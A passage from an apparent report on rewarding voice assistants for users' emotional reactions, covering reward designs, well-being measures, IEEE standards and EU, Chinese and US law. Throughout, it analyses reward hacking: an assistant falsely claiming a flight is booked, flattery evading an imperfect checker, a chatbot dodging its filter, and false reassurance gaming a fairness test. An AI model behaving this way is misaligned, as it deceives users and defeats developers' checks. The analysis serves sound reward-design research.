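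This rule would remove most false penalties. Suppose that in 1,000 turns the assistant makes 50 verifiable errors, 30 of which frustrate the user, and the user is frustrated for other reasons in another 50 turns. Suppose also that the detector catches 59% of frustrated turns and wrongly flags 28% of the rest, roughly Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates on one-word replies. It would flag about 300 turns, but only 23 of them would contain an error, so the rule would keep those 23 penalties and drop the others.

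However, penalising the assistant when users sound frustrated also gives it a reason to hide its mistakes. An assistant that admits it failed to book a flight may annoy the user and lose points, but it avoids the penalty if it falsely tells her the flight is booked, because she sounds satisfied. To avoid this, the developer has to penalise every verified error, whether or not the user noticed it. The developer can then leave frustration out of the reward and use it mainly to decide which conversations to check first.

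The rule also needs a record to check against, and although a clock keeps a log, no log shows whether the woman with the ice-cream shop received good advice.

### Maximising mood among accurate replies

The developer could first reject inaccurate replies and then choose the most pleasing of those that remain. The assistant then maximises v(y) subject to q(y) ≥ τ, where v is how pleased the user sounds after reply y, q is the reply's quality and τ is the pass mark. With τ = 0.5, the flattering advice about the ice-cream shop fails because its quality is 0.2. The kind, honest reply is chosen over the blunt one because its v is 0.2, compared with −0.2.

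If the pass mark for quality is low, a reply that encourages the woman and barely mentions the risk to her house might score 0.55 for quality and 0.6 for pleasure, which would beat the kind, honest reply. The developer could prevent this by considering only replies whose quality is close to the best available.

A checker that makes mistakes is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, training on tone alone raised the assistant's flattery from 5% to about 50% of replies. If a checker removes nine in ten flattering replies and no honest ones, the same training raises flattery to only 9%. But if the developer doubles the strength of training, flattery reaches 57%, because training favours the one in ten flattering replies that the checker can't detect.

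The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained got past its filter in a similar way, by talking users out of their trips. An accuracy check might miss that too, since a question about the weather in New York contains no false statement. The check must therefore also test whether the reply answers the question and includes the important risks.

The checker also needs the relevant facts. Without the tenant's lease, it can't determine whether her text message counts as notice. It could reject any confident claim that it can't support, so it would block "Yes, a text is fine" but allow "Check your lease tonight". But if the developer makes it too strict, the assistant may answer every difficult question by telling people to ask someone else.

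### Waiting for the outcome

The developer could ask the tenant a month later whether the advice helped, or check whether her landlord accepted the notice, instead of scoring her sigh. The best evidence for this approach comes from Liang and colleagues' experiment with an imaginary shop, where training on judgements made after the purchase led to fewer regrets.

Later reports can miss the people who were harmed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tenants lose money because the assistant falsely reassured them. A fifth of the other tenants answer the survey, but only one of the 20 does, since most of them have deleted the assistant. The developer receives 197 answers and finds harm in 0.5% of them, but the true rate is 2%. Using official records would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to collect more private information.

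The developer also has to choose the right outcome, and whether people come back is a poor one. Lehman illustrates this with a simulated person who wanders around a grid trying to meet needs such as shelter, belonging and self-esteem. In one version, the most attractive squares are also the most satisfying. In another, Lehman adds squares that seem to offer belonging and attract the person strongly but satisfy the need slowly, much as an app designed for engagement might. He expected the person to spend more time on those squares and flourish less. The model rests on a simplified theory of human needs, so it only shows how someone could visit more while benefiting less.

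### Separating the voice from the words

A developer can use emotion as the reward for an assistant's delivery and accuracy as the reward for its content. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* did this for delivery by comparing recordings of the same words. The separation is most secure when one model writes the words and another speaks them, as when EVI spoke text from an outside model, because training the voice then can't change the advice.

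When the same model chooses the words and speaks them, both signals adjust that model and can interfere with each other. Similarly, training on warm wording made Ibrahim and colleagues' models less accurate. Training on identical words may be safer, but *Optimizing Conversational Quality* did not test whether its assistant's answers stayed accurate. A developer could check by asking the assistant the same factual questions before and after training its voice.

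Separation doesn't make the delivery safe, since a light, unhurried voice can still weaken a correct warning. A better delivery signal would come from asking listeners what they would do after hearing the reply.

### Asking the same question in different moods

In this test, an actor records "I texted my landlord that I'm moving out. Does that count as notice?" in a calm voice, a sad one and a frightened one. The assistant may answer more gently or more briefly when the speaker is upset, but its answer about the notice should stay the same. Repeating this with many questions gives

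D = error rate for distressed voices − error rate for calm voices.

If D is well above zero, the assistant is less accurate with upset users.

Small tests would miss effects that matter. Suppose the assistant gets 20% of questions wrong when they are asked in a calm voice and 24.5% when they are asked in a sad one, a gap based on the effect of written sadness in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. A developer would need about 1,300 questions in each voice to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference if the two sets were independent. Using the same questions in both voices would probably reduce the number.

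An assistant can have a low D and still be dishonest. In the earlier example, composed users sound better after honesty and distressed users sound better after false reassurance. If the developer trains the assistant to treat everyone alike, it has to give them all the same kind of answer. Honesty gets a slightly higher reward when 20% of users are distressed, but at 25% it gets 0.20 and false reassurance gets 0.25. The assistant would then reassure everyone falsely and pass the test perfectly. The developer has to measure accuracy in each mood as well as the difference between moods.

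### Measuring well-being

The Hume Initiative, a nonprofit that Hume set up, has published detailed advice on checking whether an emotional AI system benefits people. *Measuring Well-being* recommends using several complementary measures, since none is perfect, so that a developer can see when one improves at the expense of another. It also warns against simply making people more positive, since someone watching a horror film wants to be frightened. It recommends controlled comparisons, such as A/B tests, before release, because observation alone can't show what caused a change.

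The advice sorts measures into three tiers:

| Tier | Self-reports | Objective measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1: day to day | Present emotions, mental health surveys | Expressions such as laughter and prosody, harmful behaviour |
| 2: longer term | Past emotions, life satisfaction, altruism | Physical health, goals achieved, events such as job loss, accurate beliefs |
| 3: less direct | Satisfaction with the product, repeated informed consent | Heart rate, sweating and similar signs |

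The Hume Initiative ranks satisfaction with a product low because people can be satisfied with tobacco. It puts prosody in the first tier, partly because developers can measure it often without interrupting users. But it recommends pairing prosody with self-reports and judging whether an expression suits the occasion, since a triumphant shout is more appropriate on a football field than in a comedy club. It also suggests measuring emotions days or weeks after people use a product, where possible. Rewarding an assistant when the user sounds pleased one second after its reply follows none of this advice.

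The second tier includes accurate beliefs, which Hume's guiding principles leave out. However, the Initiative defines accurate beliefs as those that match facts on which almost all scientists or other experts agree, and it is mainly concerned with search engines and social media. Experts have no such consensus about one tenant's lease. A developer can also meet the Initiative's standards without choosing to measure accuracy.

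Those standards grow stricter with risk and the number of users. A low-risk product with fewer than 100 daily users needs only informed consent. A product with more than a million daily users counts as high-risk if people use it for over an hour a day on average. Its developer should track at least four measures in 10,000 randomly chosen users every day and publish anonymised results.

Even that sample could miss harm to a small group. Suppose a new version lowers well-being by one point on a seven-point scale for 2% of users and leaves the rest unchanged. The average falls by 0.02. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, comparing 10,000 users of each version gives a standard error of about 0.021, so one day's results would not reliably show the drop. A month of fresh samples probably would show it, but the average still wouldn't show which users were worse off.

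Ong would require developers to show that a system does more good than harm to the people whose emotions it reads. A bank that saves money by calming its callers would not meet this test unless the callers benefited too. Ong suggests independent audits or randomised trials to check whether such systems work, because companies might not submit their methods to scientific review.

### The IEEE standards on emulated empathy

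The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, has published two documents on machines that imitate empathy. Companies can adopt them voluntarily. The first, *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014, 2024), covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotional states. Its stated purpose is to promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation.

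While the group was still drafting its standard, its chair, Ben Bland, wrote in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* that, for transparency, the makers of a system must explain how and why it selects emotional data, models people's emotions and acts on those models. The assistant's makers should therefore tell the tenant that her sigh may change what it tells other people. Bland also listed meaningful consent and limits on the use of emotional data among the group's concerns.

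The second document, IEEE 7014.1, covers companions and assistants built on general-purpose AI. The institute's standards board approved it in February 2026. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, around 70 people worked on the document's 29 recommendations, which apply from a product's first concept until its developer shuts it down. That range includes training. Under the recommendations, developers should prevent sycophancy and flattery that serves engagement, design for well-being instead of time spent in the app, and check facts.

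The Lab's summary doesn't mention training rewards, so a developer could still argue that rewarding a happy voice is designing for well-being. Hume made that claim in 2024. Andrew McStay, who chaired the group behind IEEE 7014.1, raised a related concern about Hume's work with Anthropic. In a guest post, McStay and Bakir listed "fiduciary misalignment", meaning doubt about whose interests an AI system serves, among the risks of emulated empathy.

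### What EU law covers

The AI Act's emotion rules cover emotion recognition systems, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as systems whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* explains that the Commission's guidelines treat voice analysis in call centres as emotion recognition but exclude systems that infer emotions from written text. Rewarding an assistant when its user's voice sounds relieved would therefore involve emotion recognition, unlike rewarding it when the user types "What a relief!"

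Recital 18 of the Act includes satisfaction and amusement among the emotions it lists. It excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. A developer who counted laughs might claim this exception, but would lose it by treating the laughs as evidence that users were pleased.

#### The bans

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company therefore can't give its staff an assistant that scores their mood from their voices, whether the scores are used for replies, statistics or training rewards. The ban affects training because developers can't obtain the scores from these settings.

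The EU AI Act does not protect customers in the same way as employees. According to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, a call centre may track a caller's anger or impatience by voice, provided that it doesn't track its employees' emotions at the same time. If companies learned from recorded support calls, as Cowen suggests, a European company could analyse the caller's voice but would have to keep the human agent's voice out of the emotion detector.

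Lawmakers gave scientific reasons for concern about emotion recognition. According to *Recital 44* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is unreliable, and expressions vary between cultures, between situations and within one person. Those reasons apply to customers as much as to employees. EUobserver has published a similar criticism, that the ban leaves out border management, healthcare and public services.

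The Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. An assistant that learned to calm people with lies about their symptoms might qualify. But the ban applies to selling, supplying or using such a system, and does not specifically prohibit any training reward. A regulator would have to show that the assistant used a prohibited technique and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely. False reassurance about a month's rent might not be harmful enough to qualify.

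#### The duty to inform people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally to inform the people exposed to it, except where the law permits the system for dealing with crime. The information must be clear and given no later than the first exposure. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces both requirements.

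The duty to notify people applies whether a company analyses them live or afterwards, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so it would seem to cover a company that ran a detector over stored conversations to calculate rewards. But the notice need not explain the system's purpose. The tenant's assistant could tell her that it recognises emotions without mentioning that her reaction may train it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

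Data protection law fills part of this gap. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the AI Act leaves in force, requires companies to tell people why they process their personal data. A company that uses voice recordings for training would have to disclose training as a purpose, but it wouldn't necessarily have to explain that the assistant receives a higher reward when people sound relieved.

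#### Development before release and the 2026 changes

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the latest changes kept this exclusion. A laboratory could therefore train an unreleased assistant on the voices of paid volunteers without falling under the Act, although other EU laws would still apply. The exclusion is harder to claim for a released assistant that learns from its customers.

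Annex III of the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings stricter requirements for risk management and training data. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed these requirements by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to a guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the changes did not suspend any rule already in force.

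Once the Act's high-risk duties take effect, they will clearly apply to an emotion detector. They may also apply to an assistant trained on the detector's scores if regulators treat the two as one system. In that case, the developer would have to manage, during training, the risk that the assistant falsely reassures users. This would be the Act's most direct control over a reward based on users' emotions.

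### China and the American states

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents. The report suggests that the rules affect which services companies offer, but it doesn't show whether a company may train an assistant on its users' emotional reactions.

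American states have focused on companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. Emotional AI Lab counts dozens of chatbot bills introduced in the first weeks of 2026. California already had a law in force. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial when users might think otherwise, and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. These duties cover what happens in conversations, so a developer could meet them and still train the companion by rewarding it when users sound happy.

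New York has moved to bar companion chatbots for minors. A ban would limit training indirectly, since a company can't learn from the voices of children who don't use its product, but it would not change how the company trains on adults.
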